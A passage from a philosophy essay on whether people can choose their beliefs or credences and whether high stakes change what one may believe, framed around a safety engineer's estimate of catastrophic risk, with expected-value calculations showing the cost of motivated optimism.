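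Winters leaves intact a weaker principle, that nobody can be fully aware of a belief and also think that only their will sustains it. Other philosophers still defend something closer to Williams's conclusion. Hieronymi (2011) argues in *Believing at Will* that nothing could be both a belief and something done at will in the relevant sense. This fits her view that believing something means settling whether it is true, and that the benefits of believing it have no bearing on that question.

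Alston's own argument was psychological. He asked readers whether they could start believing that the United States is still a British colony for $500 million. He was sure he couldn't, and doubted anyone could. Sharon Ryan replies that a driver who sees a mother and child by the road could not run them over for a million dollars, yet still drives past them freely. Alston's example also concerns a claim everyone knows is false, whereas the engineer only wants to be more confident of something that is already likely. On uncertain questions, Alston thought people automatically believe whichever answer seems more probable. When they seem to choose, he thought, they are either mistaken about having a choice or just adopting a claim as a basis for action.

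### Deciding when the evidence leaves room

Carl Ginet thinks people can decide to believe something. In one of his cases, a driver 50 miles into a trip wonders whether they locked the front door and decides to believe that they did. Rosell (2009), in *A New Rejection of Doxastic Voluntarism*, explains these cases as acceptance, which means treating a claim as true when planning or acting, whatever one's credence in it. That seems right about the driver, who could decide not to turn back and still think there was a 5% chance that the door was unlocked.

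Nickel (2010), in *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis*, describes a choice between believing and suspending judgment that doesn't depend on convenience. A birdwatcher has a fairly clear view of what looks like a goldfinch, but has some reason to think that a similar species has moved into the area. Nickel holds that the birdwatcher could reasonably do either, and that a trusting person will tend to believe it is a goldfinch, while a wary person will tend to suspend judgment.

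Roeber gives the most careful argument of this kind in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*. In Roeber's example, you have sat through a murder trial, and you think the evidence makes it reasonable to believe that Jones did it, but also reasonable to suspend judgment. You don't feel that you have to do either, and disbelief attracts you less than both. Roeber calls this an equipollent case. You decide to believe that Jones did it, and you carry out the decision by thinking "Okay, Jones did it" in an effort to get the answer right. If that judgment is itself a belief, you have believed at will. Some philosophers think a judgment is only a mental act that may or may not cause a belief. Roeber isn't certain that they are wrong, but argues that opponents of voluntarism can't just assume that they are right. The argument only requires you to think that the evidence permits both belief and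 suspension of judgment, whether or not it does.

Even if Roeber is right, that does little to show that the engineer can choose a credence of 2%. The engineer thinks the evidence supports 10%, so 2% doesn't seem equally reasonable to them. They also have a different motive from the person in the trial case, who is trying to get the answer right, because they want the lower credence so that they can sleep.

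Matthias Steup defends a much wider freedom. Many philosophers think an action can be free even if earlier causes determine it, as long as it responds to the person's reasons. Steup argues that beliefs can be free in the same way. He calls it "chauvinism" to count responsiveness to practical reasons as freedom but not responsiveness to evidence. This kind of freedom may be enough to make people responsible for their beliefs, but an engineer whose credence responds to the evidence will still have a credence of 10%.

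Rik Peels offers a case where someone can believe for a practical reason. A reliable mind-reader, Dr. Transparent, will pay you $10 if you come to believe that you will receive $10, and nothing if you believe that you won't. Whichever you believe will be true, so you can choose the profitable belief and still care about the truth. *"Believing at will is possible" – or is it?* (2023) objects that when you choose, you have no more reason to expect the money than not to. Since your evidence hasn't changed, it is hard to see what would make your new state a belief rather than a sentence you are repeating to yourself. A moment later you could notice that you had formed the belief and expect the money on that basis, but you would then be responding to new evidence in the ordinary way.

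The objection is serious, but it may rule out too much. Before you decide whether to go to the cinema tonight, you may have no more evidence that you will go than that you won't. Once you decide to go, you expect to go. If a decision can support an expectation in that case, perhaps it can with Dr. Transparent too. In any case, choosing a credence this way works only when believing something makes it true, and the engineer's credence has almost no effect on the chance of a catastrophe.

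### Choosing 2%, or 8%

The arguments so far concern outright beliefs, and philosophers have written much less about control over credences. Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, explains why a precise credence may be harder to choose than a belief. If you have forgotten whether "cemetery" ends in "-ery" or "-ary", you can toss a coin and still be trying to spell it correctly, because both endings seem equally likely to be right. A precise credence never leaves such a tie, because under a strictly proper scoring rule, an engineer at exactly 10% expects that figure to be more accurate than any other. Under the Brier rule, the engineer expects to lose only a sixteenth as much accuracy by moving to 8% as by moving to 2%, but still expects to lose some. If adjusting a credence involves trying to be accurate, the engineer can't deliberately make either move.

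This argument applies only to credences that obey the laws of probability. It also works only if preferring one's own credence to any other is part of having a credence. Otherwise, it would show only that choosing another credence is irrational rather than impossible.

The move to 8% is different in practice because few people can tell by introspection whether their confidence is 8% or 10%. An engineer who starts saying "8%" may be no less confident than before. Even if the engineer's confidence does fall, a change too small to notice is unlikely to help them sleep.

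Vague evidence does leave more room to choose a credence. Many philosophers represent a person without a precise credence as a committee whose members each assign an exact probability. If the engineer's credence covers the range from 5% to 15%, one member expects 5% to be the most accurate figure and another expects 15% to be. The engineer has no further credence that would decide between them, so Schultheis's argument no longer rules out choosing. This freedom should arise more often with unprecedented events than with rain, because rain forecasters have long records to narrow the range.

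However, the range doesn't let the engineer choose 2%. Under the Brier rule, each committee member expects a credence to be less accurate the further it is from their own. Every member at 5% or above therefore expects 2% to be less accurate than 5%. They disagree about whether 8% is more accurate than 5%, so the engineer might be able to choose 8%.

Even 5%, the most comforting figure in the range, would be hard to defend. Suppose the evidence permits any credence in the range, but the engineer isn't sure whether the range begins at 4%, 5% or 6%. A credence of 6% is reasonable in all three cases, but 5% is unreasonable if the range begins at 6%. Schultheis argues that a rational person won't hold a credence they think may be unreasonable when they are certain that another is reasonable, and uses this argument against permissivism, the view that one body of evidence can allow more than one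 rational belief or credence. If permissivism is false, the engineer may have to adopt the whole range as their credence instead of picking a figure from it.

A person might be able to choose a credence directly if having one just means being disposed to make certain decisions. Pruss (2018), in *Voluntariness of beliefs*, points out that people can resolve to act in a certain way, and that a successful resolution disposes them to do so. The engineer could resolve to bet and plan like someone at 2%, and on a strict betting interpretation would then have a credence of 2%. Pruss is inclined to say that people do sometimes have direct control over their beliefs, but also that credences are more than dispositions to decide. The engineer's case supports the second claim, because someone could bet at 2% as a result of a resolution and still lie awake thinking about the 10%. That person would make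 the worse decisions and get none of the comfort.

### Pascal's advice and other indirect routes

Pascal knew that some people would find his wager convincing and still be unable to believe. He told them to behave as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, and promised that belief would follow "quite naturally". The engineer could try the same method by having lunch with the least worried colleagues, reading about past technologies that turned out to be safe, and talking as if the danger were small. Alston doubted that such projects are reliable enough to count as control over belief, since sincere people can follow them for years and fail. But they sometimes succeed, which may be enough for the engineer.

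Indirect ways of lowering a credence, such as reading reassuring articles or spending time with calm colleagues, succeed partly by changing what evidence a person sees. Suppose an engineer wants to lower their credence in a catastrophe from 10% to 2%. That changes the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 49, so good reasoning would require evidence about 5.4 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Reassuring articles aren't strong enough evidence if the engineer went looking for them, because some would have turned up either way, and the same is true of colleagues chosen for being calm. An engineer who fully allowed for these choices would stay at 10%, so the method works only on someone who forgets how they chose the evidence or doesn't correct for it.

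The engineer can't count on reaching 2% by honest testing either. Before a test, the current credence has to equal the average of the credences the test might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. If a test has an 80% chance of lowering a credence of 10% to 2%, it must have a 20% chance of raising it to an average of 42%.

A person can also influence their credence more subtly, by stopping an inquiry early. Suppose the first results are good and lower the engineer's credence to 2%, and the engineer then cancels the remaining tests for fear of worse results. If the engineer weighed the first results fairly, the evidence now supports 2%, so an evidentialist would object to cancelling the tests but not to the credence itself. Clifford's shipowner did something similar when he sent the ship out without an inspection, although he had no good results to begin with.

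### Remembering why

Suppose the engineer reaches 2% by avoiding bad news and later remembers doing so. Buckareff argues that when people notice that they believe something, they need to be able to find some evidence for it. If they can't, they think both that a claim is true and that there is no reason to think so, which makes the belief very hard or impossible to keep. The engineer got to 2% by not reading the incident reports, which is a reason to distrust the figure. If the engineer then goes back over what they know, they will end up near 10% again.

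A chosen credence may last longer than a chosen belief that has no evidence for it. Even at 10%, the engineer thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, so reassuring facts will always be available. A tired person who wants to sleep may not notice that those facts support 10% and not 2%, because that takes some care.

Forgetting would help, but it is hard to do on purpose. Dion Scott-Kakures compares willing a belief to carrying out a plan to forget something, which you can't finish while you still have the plan in mind. Bennett's Credamites automatically forget that they willed a belief, and even they usually lose the belief if they find out where it came from. The engineer would have to forget both the decision to seek reassurance and much of the evidence for a 10% credence, which they see every day at work.

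Compartmentalizing would require less. Schultheis discusses the idea that people with apparently contradictory credences have several separate systems of belief, each consistent in itself, which guide them in different settings. An engineer like this might have a credence of 10% at work and 2% in bed. But this would last only while the settings stayed apart, and a midnight call from the laboratory could end it. Many decisions also belong to neither setting, such as whether to change jobs or support a new safety law, and it isn't clear which credence would guide them.

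### Control and blame

Alston argued that people have no duties to believe one thing and not another, because someone who ought to do something must be able to do it, and people don't have enough control over their beliefs. If he is right, we can't blame anyone simply for having a motivated credence. But the principle that "ought" implies "can" is also a problem for pragmatists, because if the engineer can't adopt a credence of 2% for the sake of sleep, it can't be true that they ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rinard and other pragmatists acknowledge that their view depends on people having a good deal of control over what they believe.

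Feldman thinks people can have obligations to believe things even if they can't control what they believe. Some obligations come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly even if they are bad at it, and believers likewise ought to follow the evidence. This explains how we can criticise a credence of 2% even if the person didn't choose it. It explains blame less well, because we can think someone is a bad teacher without thinking it is their fault.

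Peels ties blame to what people can influence. On his view, someone believes responsibly if they had control over what influenced the belief and either met their intellectual obligations or had an excuse. An engineer who skipped the incident reports was fully able to read them, so she can't defend her comfortable credence by saying she didn't choose it. The obligations plausibly include gathering more evidence when more is at stake, thinking through what it implies, and habitually looking for evidence against one's own view. *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism* (2025) grounds responsibility partly in self-deception, because people can deceive themselves but can also monitor and correct their own thinking.

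Much wishful thinking is unplanned. An engineer whose estimate drifted from 10% to 2% over several years may never have chosen to lower it, but they could have written down their reasons for the original figure or asked a sceptical colleague to check the new one. How much they are to blame for not doing so depends on whether they knew that people's estimates tend to drift towards what they want to be true, and on how many others relied on the figure. A safety engineer therefore has less excuse than a worried member of the public with the same credence.

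Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people attribute more voluntary control over beliefs to others than to themselves. One likely reason is that we know our own evidence and reasoning much better than anyone else's. In an argument about p(doom), people on each side may therefore be too quick to conclude that their opponents chose a number because they liked it.

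## Whether high stakes change what one may believe

The practical reasons in the engineer's case, such as better sleep, are all benefits of having a certain credence. Practical matters might also affect how much evidence people need to be justified in believing something, with stronger evidence required when a mistake would do great harm. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment, and it is natural to apply it to catastrophes, since mistakes about them could be among the most harmful.

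### The bank, the train and the release

Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, adapts the best-known example from the philosopher Jason Stanley. Hannah is driving home on a Friday and means to deposit her pay cheque, but the queues at the bank are long. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, so she concludes that it will be open tomorrow and drives on. In one version, she has no bills to pay. In the other, her mortgage payment is due on Sunday, her account is nearly empty, and she could lose her home if the money isn't there. Her evidence is the same in both versions, and the bank will in fact be open. Many philosophers judge that her belief is rational when she has no bills to pay, but not when she could lose her home.

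Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, discuss a similar pair of cases by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. You are at a station in Boston, and a stranger says that the train stops in Foxboro. If you are going to see friends in Providence and hardly care where else the train stops, you can believe him. But if your career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly, it seems you shouldn't believe him until you have checked.

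Encroachers also argue from the principle that you don't know something if you couldn't rationally act as if it were true. Ross and Schroeder (2011) discuss this principle in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*. With your career at stake, you couldn't rationally board the train without checking, so by this principle you don't know that it stops in Foxboro. Whether it is rational to act on a claim depends on how bad an error would be, so if the principle is right, whether you know the claim depends on that too.

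Suppose a company's safety engineer has a credence of 98% that a new system is safe, meaning that it doesn't have a certain dangerous fault. While the system runs in a sealed test hall, the fault would only ruin a day's work, so the engineer can say "it's safe" and get on with other things. After release, the same fault could cause a catastrophe. If encroachment is true, 98% may be enough to justify the engineer's belief during testing, but too low when the company is deciding whether to release the system.

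Pragmatic encroachment differs from pragmatism about belief. An encroacher thinks the possible catastrophe increases the amount of evidence the engineer needs, however pleasant or useful it would be to believe that the system is safe. Leary (2021) argues in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* that the two debates are separate. Someone can think that comfort is a reason to believe in an afterlife but that only evidence affects whether the belief is epistemically justified. Someone else can deny that comfort is any reason for belief and still think that Hannah needs better evidence when her home is at risk.

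However, encroachers may have trouble excluding the benefits of holding a belief from what justifies it. They usually want Hannah's mortgage to affect whether her belief is justified, but not bribes or threats. Worsnip has argued that none of the most promising principles for making this distinction succeeds. The judgments that encroachers start from are also in some doubt. Quanbeck and Worsnip cite experiments in which high stakes had little or no effect on whether people said that someone knew something.

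### Believing that the system is safe, and relying on it

Suppose that releasing a safe system gains 10 units of value, releasing a faulty one loses 1,000, and holding the system back gains and loses nothing. If the engineer has a credence of 98% that the system is safe, the expected value of release is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −10.2 units. The engineer therefore can't rationally act as if the system were safe.

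On the simplest account of encroachment, believing something just means having a high enough credence in it to act as if it were true. A credence of 98% is high enough in the test hall but not at the release meeting, so the engineer no longer counts as believing it there, despite being just as confident. Ross and Schroeder attribute this view to Brian Weatherson, Dorit Ganson and, on a natural reading, Fantl and McGrath. Most defenders of encroachment agree that the credence itself should depend only on the evidence.

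Ross and Schroeder think that this account misdescribes belief. If you believe something that turns out to be false, you were wrong about it, whereas if you merely had a credence of 99%, you could fairly reply that you had left the question open. They propose that believing a claim involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true in your reasoning. People need this tendency because they can't consider everything that might go wrong. In one of their examples, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD and is choosing between two trains. If he stopped to consider every remote possibility, such as a mugger taking his money, the shop would close before he decided.

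People can override this tendency when an error would be terrible. Ross and Schroeder imagine Sarah making lunch for a nephew with a severe peanut allergy. Someone has told her which of two similar sandwiches contains almond butter and which contains peanut butter. She would rely on this if she were serving another guest, but with her nephew she treats it as merely probable and gives him tuna instead. The safety engineer could likewise take the system's safety for granted all week and then, at the release meeting, reason about the 2% chance of a fault.

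A chapter called *Rationality* describes a similar safeguard, a disposition to switch from believing a claim to thinking it highly probable when taking it for granted would be too risky. This disposition has to work without conscious deliberation, because someone who deliberates about whether to doubt a claim is already doubting it.

Elizabeth Jackson thinks all this can be explained without encroachment. She is a dualist about belief and credence, meaning she holds that they are separate attitudes and that neither reduces to the other. Beliefs make reasoning quick, but credences are more precise, so people should rely on their credences when the stakes rise. They can do this without giving up their beliefs. A surgeon may be justified in believing that the left kidney is the diseased one and still check the notes before operating. In *Belief and Credence*, Jackson argues more generally that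 debates about encroachment depend on which of the two attitudes people have in mind.

Leary also denies that the standards for justified belief change, but allows that Hannah really ought to suspend judgment when her home is at risk. The risk is the wrong kind of reason against the belief, so it doesn't affect how well the evidence supports it. Leary compares Hannah to an employee who has excellent evidence that her boss is admirable, though there is a small chance that he is secretly a sexual harasser. If she admires him, she will work late to impress him and may end up alone with a harasser. That is a good reason to be wary of admiring him, but it doesn't make him less admirable. Hannah's belief is risky in the same way, since it will harm her only if it is false and she acts on it.

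Leary's comparison is persuasive, and it leads to the same advice for the safety engineer as encroachment does. The remaining dispute is whether the engineer at the meeting still has a justified belief that the system is safe, which could affect what the engineer says. On Jackson's view, "I believe it's safe, but I wouldn't release it" might be reasonable to say. But colleagues could easily hear only the first half, so the engineer would do better to say that there is a 2% chance of a fault.

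Schroeder raises a further difficulty for accounts on which beliefs come and go with the stakes. Sam is riding a Ferris wheel and has a constant credence of 98% that her seatbelt would hold if she leaned out. She believes it would hold when she is at the bottom, where she could fall only four feet, but not when she is at the top, where she could fall to her death. If beliefs affect which bets people accept, Sam might pay 2 cents at the top for a ticket that pays $1 if the belt would fail, and 99 cents at the bottom for one that pays $1 if it would hold. She would then have paid $1.01 for a certain return of $1. Encroachers who think only credences guide action can avoid this result. But at the bottom, Sam would still know that she was about to give up a belief she regards as true.

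Encroachers can reply that it may be irrational to drop a belief merely because the stakes have changed. Schroeder points out that people tend to keep beliefs once they have formed them, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls "seizing and freezing". This tendency could be dangerous on a safety team, because an engineer who decided during testing that the system was safe could take that belief into the release meeting without noticing that it was formed under a less demanding standard. Ross and Schroeder's account seems better suited to this problem, because the engineer can keep the belief but has to stop relying on it.

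### Gao's credal pragmatism

So far the credence has stayed at 98%. In *Credal Pragmatism*, Gao argues that stakes change people's beliefs by changing their credences. The main evidence is an experiment that Mayseless and Kruglanski published in 1987. Participants tried to identify twelve digits that flashed briefly on a screen, and could look at each one as often as they liked. The experimenters told one group that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions, which was meant to make them want a quick answer. They promised another group an attractive reward for getting every digit right, and gave a third group no special instructions. After each look, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

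| Group | Average first confidence | Average number of looks | Average final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to form clear-cut opinions | 50.8 | 3.2 | 78.0 |
| No special instructions | 34.8 | 5.1 | 58.0 |
| Promised a reward for complete accuracy | 27.4 | 18.3 | 90.8 |

People in a hurry looked fewer times than the group without instructions, but were more confident when they settled on an answer. If practical pressures only changed the threshold for belief, they should have settled for less confidence. Gao concludes that hurry inflates confidence and that caution reduces it. The study relied on people's own ratings, and a reward for reading digits involves much lower stakes than a catastrophe. Still, the experiment suggests how caution can be useful. The people who wanted the reward began with the least confidence and looked 18 times, so they had much better evidence when they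 stopped.

Gao (2022), in *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, argues that credences *should* respond to stakes, all things considered. In her example, after tasting some free samples, you have a credence of 0.8 that a sandwich contains no peanuts. If your guest has a serious peanut allergy, your credence falls to 0.7 and you check again. If the guest has no allergy and will arrive any minute, it rises to 0.9 and you buy the sandwich. In general, high stakes move a credence towards 0.5, and urgency moves it towards 0 or 1.

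Gao grants that following the evidence alone may be more accurate in principle than this way of forming credences, but doubts that people can do it well. They would have to notice every practical influence on their confidence, including unconscious ones, and correct for it with calculations that even trained people often get wrong. People are already sensitive to stakes, so forming credences this way takes no such effort. This sensitivity also makes them careful when an error would be serious and quick when delay would be harmful.

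The usual objection is that such a person will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose the safety engineer's credence in safety falls from 98% to 95% during the release meeting and returns to 98% afterwards, without any new evidence. During the meeting, the engineer would pay $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if the system is faulty. Afterwards, the engineer would pay $98 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is safe. The two tickets cost $103 and pay $100 in total, whether or not the system is faulty. Gao accepts that this shows a failure of ideal rationality, but replies that people hardly ever meet a bookmaker who knows their credences and can exploit them. *Credal Encroachment in a Two-stage Model* (Hu 2023) also defends the view that stakes affect rational credences.

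### Counting the loss twice

A more serious problem is that the expected-value calculation already includes the size of the loss. If a large loss also raises the credence in a fault, it affects the result twice. The table gives the expected value of releasing the system, again assuming that a safe release gains 10 units. The middle column uses the evidence-based credence of 2% in a fault, and the last column uses 5%, because thinking about the stakes has raised the engineer's credence.

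| Loss if the system is faulty | Expected value at 2% | Expected value at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 400 | 1.8 | −10.5 |
| 1,000 | −10.2 | −40.5 |

The problem is clearest in the row for a loss of 400 units. This is forty times the loss of 10 units, so at a credence of 2% the expected loss rises from 0.2 to 8 units, and release is still worthwhile. If the larger loss also raises the credence to 5%, the expected loss becomes 20 units, a hundred times what it was, and the company holds back a system that it should have released. Schroeder makes the underlying point about Hannah, whose high credence that the bank will be open doesn't expose her to extra danger when her home is at stake, because she can multiply the small chance that it will be closed by the large loss and decide to queue.

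Gao's best reply is that ordinary people don't make this calculation. Gao describes decision theory as a sophisticated technical tool that would take most people more effort than it was worth. Someone who buys a sandwich because they feel confident about it never multiplies a probability by a loss. The allergy affects their decision only by lowering their confidence, so they count it once. Gao thinks experts mostly use professional tools and objective data, so changes in their own confidence matter much less. And if one mistake could be irreversible, it is reasonable to give up a little accuracy for a margin of safety.

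This defence works well for choosing sandwiches but is much weaker for existential risk. No instrument can replace an expert's judgment about an unprecedented catastrophe, so an expert's credence may be the main input to other people's calculations. If the engineer reports 5% because the stakes are frightening, government analysts may multiply that figure by the full loss without knowing that the engineer has already allowed for the size of the loss.

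Moving credences towards 50% doesn't always provide a margin of safety either. It makes someone with a 10% credence in catastrophe more cautious, but it could take someone at 70% down to 60%, making them less cautious about a danger they had good evidence for.

Gao gives the example of a passenger who overestimates the chance of dying in a plane crash, which is about one in 188,364, and spends $10 on flight insurance. Gao thinks few people would call this irrational, since the insurance costs little and the feeling of security is worth something. But precautions against global catastrophes can cost billions, and there are many possible catastrophes. A government that overestimated the chances of all of them might spend its money on the most frightening ones instead of the most likely. If it wants a margin of safety, it can add one openly, for example by requiring the expected benefit of a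 risky project to be at least twice the expected loss.

### Why encroachment seldom helps the optimist

Encroachment gives little support to an engineer who wants to believe that everything will be fine, because a larger possible loss makes it harder to treat safety as settled. If release would gain 10 units, the engineer needs a credence in safety of about 99% to justify risking a loss of 1,000, and about 99.99% to justify risking a loss of 100,000. If encroachment is true, the engineer may need far more evidence to tell the release meeting that this system is safe than to say the same about a coffee machine.

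High stakes can make pessimistic beliefs harder to justify too. Someone with a credence of 95% that civilisation will end within ten years may be tempted to believe it outright, spend their pension and give up their career. If they are wrong, they will be poor for a long time. According to pragmatic encroachment, they should therefore keep treating survival as a real possibility, though their credence can stay at 95%.

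Some encroachers think that a belief can require less evidence when failing to hold it would be bad. In a case that Quanbeck and Worsnip discuss, your close friend, an entirely average student, is starting a PhD in a field where about a quarter of students never finish. You might wrong your friend by refusing to believe that they will succeed. An optimist could say that we similarly owe it to one another to believe that humanity will survive. Even if that were right, it would support only the outright belief, not a lower credence in catastrophe. The chance that the friend will drop out is still about 25%, and an engineer with a credence of 10% in catastrophe should keep that credence.

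If Gao's view is correct, urgency pushes high credences higher, so a deadline could raise a company's confidence in a system's safety from 98% to 99.5%. That would cut the perceived risk from 2% to 0.5% just when the company had the least time to check. Release decisions often combine great danger with urgency, and Gao's account gives no exact rule for balancing the two. These problems are a reason not to treat people's natural sensitivity to practical pressures as a guide to rational credences about catastrophe.

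Leary reports that Worsnip distinguishes how much depends on whether a claim is true from how much depends on whether someone believes and acts on it. Most people who worry about catastrophes are not deciding whether to release a technology. For them, everything may depend on whether the technology is safe, but almost nothing depends on whether they believe it is. Worsnip points out that the standard arguments for encroachment apply only when a lot depends on the belief. The arguments therefore give much more reason to require extra evidence from the safety engineer than from a member of the public, who could perhaps believe that the technology was safe on the ordinary amount of evidence. If that person were voting on a safety law, more would depend on their belief.

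### Choosing among the attitudes that the evidence permits

Permissivism, which Schultheis argues against, has some appeal for credences. It seems absurd that some evidence should permit a credence of 0.8136 but forbid 0.8137. Quanbeck and Worsnip defend permissivism about outright beliefs. In their example, two Manchester City fans, Liam and Noel, have built a statistical model that gives their team a 90% chance of beating Norwich, and both have a credence of 0.9 in a win. Liam, who minds being wrong less than Noel does, believes that City will win, while Noel suspends judgment. Quanbeck and Worsnip think that neither is making a mistake, and that either could reasonably have taken the other's attitude.

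They then propose that when the evidence permits more than one attitude, practical reasons may determine which one you should hold. In the train case, the stranger's remark permits you either to believe that the train stops in Foxboro or to suspend judgment, whatever the stakes. If your career depends on getting there, you ought to suspend judgment, because a mistake would be so damaging. The belief would be imprudent but still epistemically justified. This view leads to much the same advice as encroachment without making justification depend on the stakes. It also avoids weighing evidence against benefits in these cases, since benefits matter only in deciding among attitudes the evidence already permits.

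This proposal gives comfort a larger role than encroachment does, because Quanbeck and Worsnip allow any practical consideration, even a bribe, to help with the choice. An engineer with a credence of 98% that the system is safe might be permitted either to believe that it is or to suspend judgment, and better sleep could count in favour of believing it. But the possible catastrophe would count against believing it, and at a release meeting it should easily outweigh one person's sleep. A retired engineer whose beliefs no longer guided any decisions could have much better reason to choose the comforting belief.

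The proposal doesn't let either of them change the 98%. Quanbeck and Worsnip take no position on whether evidence ever permits more than one credence. Suppose it does, and an engineer's evidence about a catastrophe permits any credence from 5% to 15%. If the engineer could choose within this range for practical reasons, comfort would favour 5% and caution would favour 15%. Choosing 15% because the catastrophe would be so bad, and then multiplying it by the loss, would again count the loss twice. Choosing 5% for comfort would give the catastrophe only a third of the weight it would have at 15%. The decision-maker would do better to work out what follows from both 5% and 15%.

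### How wide the permitted range is for existential risk

The range of reasonable credences is probably wide, because without a track record forecasters have to weigh very different kinds of evidence against each other. Humanity has survived every technology so far, but that may be weak evidence about a technology with new abilities. Two careful people could disagree about how much that history matters without either making an obvious mistake.

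The spread of published estimates is a poor measure of the range of permissible credences. Forecasters have different evidence and mean different things by "doom", and some have made mistakes. Some may also have chosen a number because they liked it. If these motivated estimates counted towards the permissible range, wishful thinking would widen it and so make more wishful thinking permissible.

Even if the evidence determines how wide the range is, somebody still has to judge where it ends. A person who wants to hold a credence of 2% is badly placed to judge whether 2% is permissible, for the same reason that Clifford's shipowner was badly placed to inspect his ship. It would help to write down the range before thinking about which end is more comfortable. The engineer could also ask informed people who have nothing to gain from a low estimate whether they find the reasoning for 2% acceptable,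 even if they would choose another figure.

A wide range of permissible credences may also limit the comfort of choosing a low one. If the evidence is thin enough to permit 2%, it may well permit 30% too. Someone who chose 2% would then have to admit that a reasonable person with the same evidence could think catastrophe fifteen times as likely. For a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss could be anything from 20 to 300 units, and choosing 2% in order to sleep better would not narrow that range.

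### Rudner and Jeffrey on reporting probabilities

Philosophers of science had a version of this debate in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

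Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities, and the people who make decisions can weigh the consequences. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine might go either to children or to animals. An error would be much worse if children received it, so no single decision to accept that the vaccine is safe would suit both uses. A single probability would suit both, just as the safety engineer could give the same 98% to the managers of the test hall and to the people deciding on the release.

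Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, so the question of how much evidence is enough arises again. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis about that degree. This seems right, so engineers can have a credence of 98% without first settling whether 98% is exactly correct.

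Even so, Jeffrey's division of labour is hard to follow completely. Before reporting anything, the engineer has to decide when to stop testing and whether an ambiguous result counts as a failure, and both decisions can reasonably depend on how bad a mistake would be. More testing doesn't harm the estimate, since it only adds evidence, but counting every ambiguous result as a failure raises the reported chance of a fault. An engineer who does this to be cautious should say so when giving the figure, so that the company doesn't add a second allowance for the same danger.

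## What a shifted credence costs in decisions

Even if pragmatists are right that better sleep is a reason for the engineer to hold a credence of 2%, that reason would still have to outweigh the harm of acting on the wrong number. Scoring rules measure the error only in arbitrary units, but for a particular decision we can calculate the harm in the same units as the catastrophe.

### A precaution that looks wasteful at 2%

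Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units, and the engineer can take a precaution that costs 3 units and halves the catastrophe's probability. At a credence of c, the precaution reduces the expected loss from 100c to 50c, so it is worth taking if 50c is more than 3. The break-even credence is 6%.

At the evidence-based 10%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 5 units, for a net gain of 2. At 2%, it seems to prevent a loss of only 1 unit. The engineer would reject the precaution and think they had saved 2 units, when on the evidence they had lost 2. The lower credence is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed 2 units.

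How much 2 units matter depends on what the units stand for. If the catastrophe is a flood that would do $100,000 of damage to someone's own house, 2 units are $2,000, and the owner might gladly pay that for years of better sleep. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, 2 units are 20,000 deaths.

A shift from 10% to 7% doesn't change this decision, because 7% is still above the break-even point, but it could change others the engineer will face. A precaution that costs 4 units and also halves the risk has a break-even credence of 8%, so an engineer at 7% would turn it down and miss a net gain of 1 unit. Nobody can list in advance all the decisions that a credence will affect. If their break-even points are spread evenly, doubling the shift quadruples the harm, because it reverses twice as many decisions and doubles the average loss from each mistake.

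### When precaution comes in degrees

The same pattern appears when the engineer chooses how much precaution to take. Let x be the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes, p the evidence-based credence, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. The precaution lowers the expected loss by pLx and costs Kx²/2, where K is larger if the risk is harder to reduce. The cost rises with the square of x because people usually make cheap improvements, such as an extra inspection, before expensive ones, such as a redesign.

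The net benefit is pLx − Kx²/2. A little more precaution adds benefit at the rate pL and cost at the rate Kx, so the best level is where these are equal, at x = pL/K. An engineer with a credence of c chooses x = cL/K instead. On the evidence, the best level has a net benefit of p²L²/(2K), and the engineer's choice has a net benefit of (2pc − c²)L²/(2K). The difference is the harm done by acting on c:

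L²(c − p)²/(2K).

The table shows the results for L = 100, K = 20 and p = 10%.

| Credence held | Share of the risk removed | Net benefit on the evidence | Harm from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 7% | 35% | 2.275 | 0.225 |
| 9% | 45% | 2.475 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 18% | 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Small shifts do little harm here. Moving from 10% to 9% does 0.025 units of harm, while moving from 10% to 2%, a shift eight times as large, does 1.6 units, or 64 times as much. The harm also grows with the square of the loss, L. If L doubles to 200 and K stays the same, moving to 2% does 6.4 units of harm instead of 1.6.

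This growth has a limit, because nobody can remove more than the whole risk. If the loss were 1,000 units and K stayed the same, even a credence of 2% would lead the engineer to remove the whole risk, so the shift would do no harm. Optimism is safe when a danger is so large, and so cheap to eliminate, that any reasonable credence leads to the same decision, though few catastrophic risks are that cheap to eliminate.

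Suppose the engineer gains 0.1 units of comfort for each percentage point taken off the credence. With L = 100, moving to 2% brings 0.8 units of comfort but does 1.6 units of harm, which leaves the engineer worse off overall. Moving to 8% brings 0.2 units of comfort and does 0.1 units of harm, the best net result of any credence. If the loss were 200 units, the best shift would be only half a percentage point. A pragmatist can therefore defend a little optimism, but probably too little for the engineer to notice.

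### Optimal expectations

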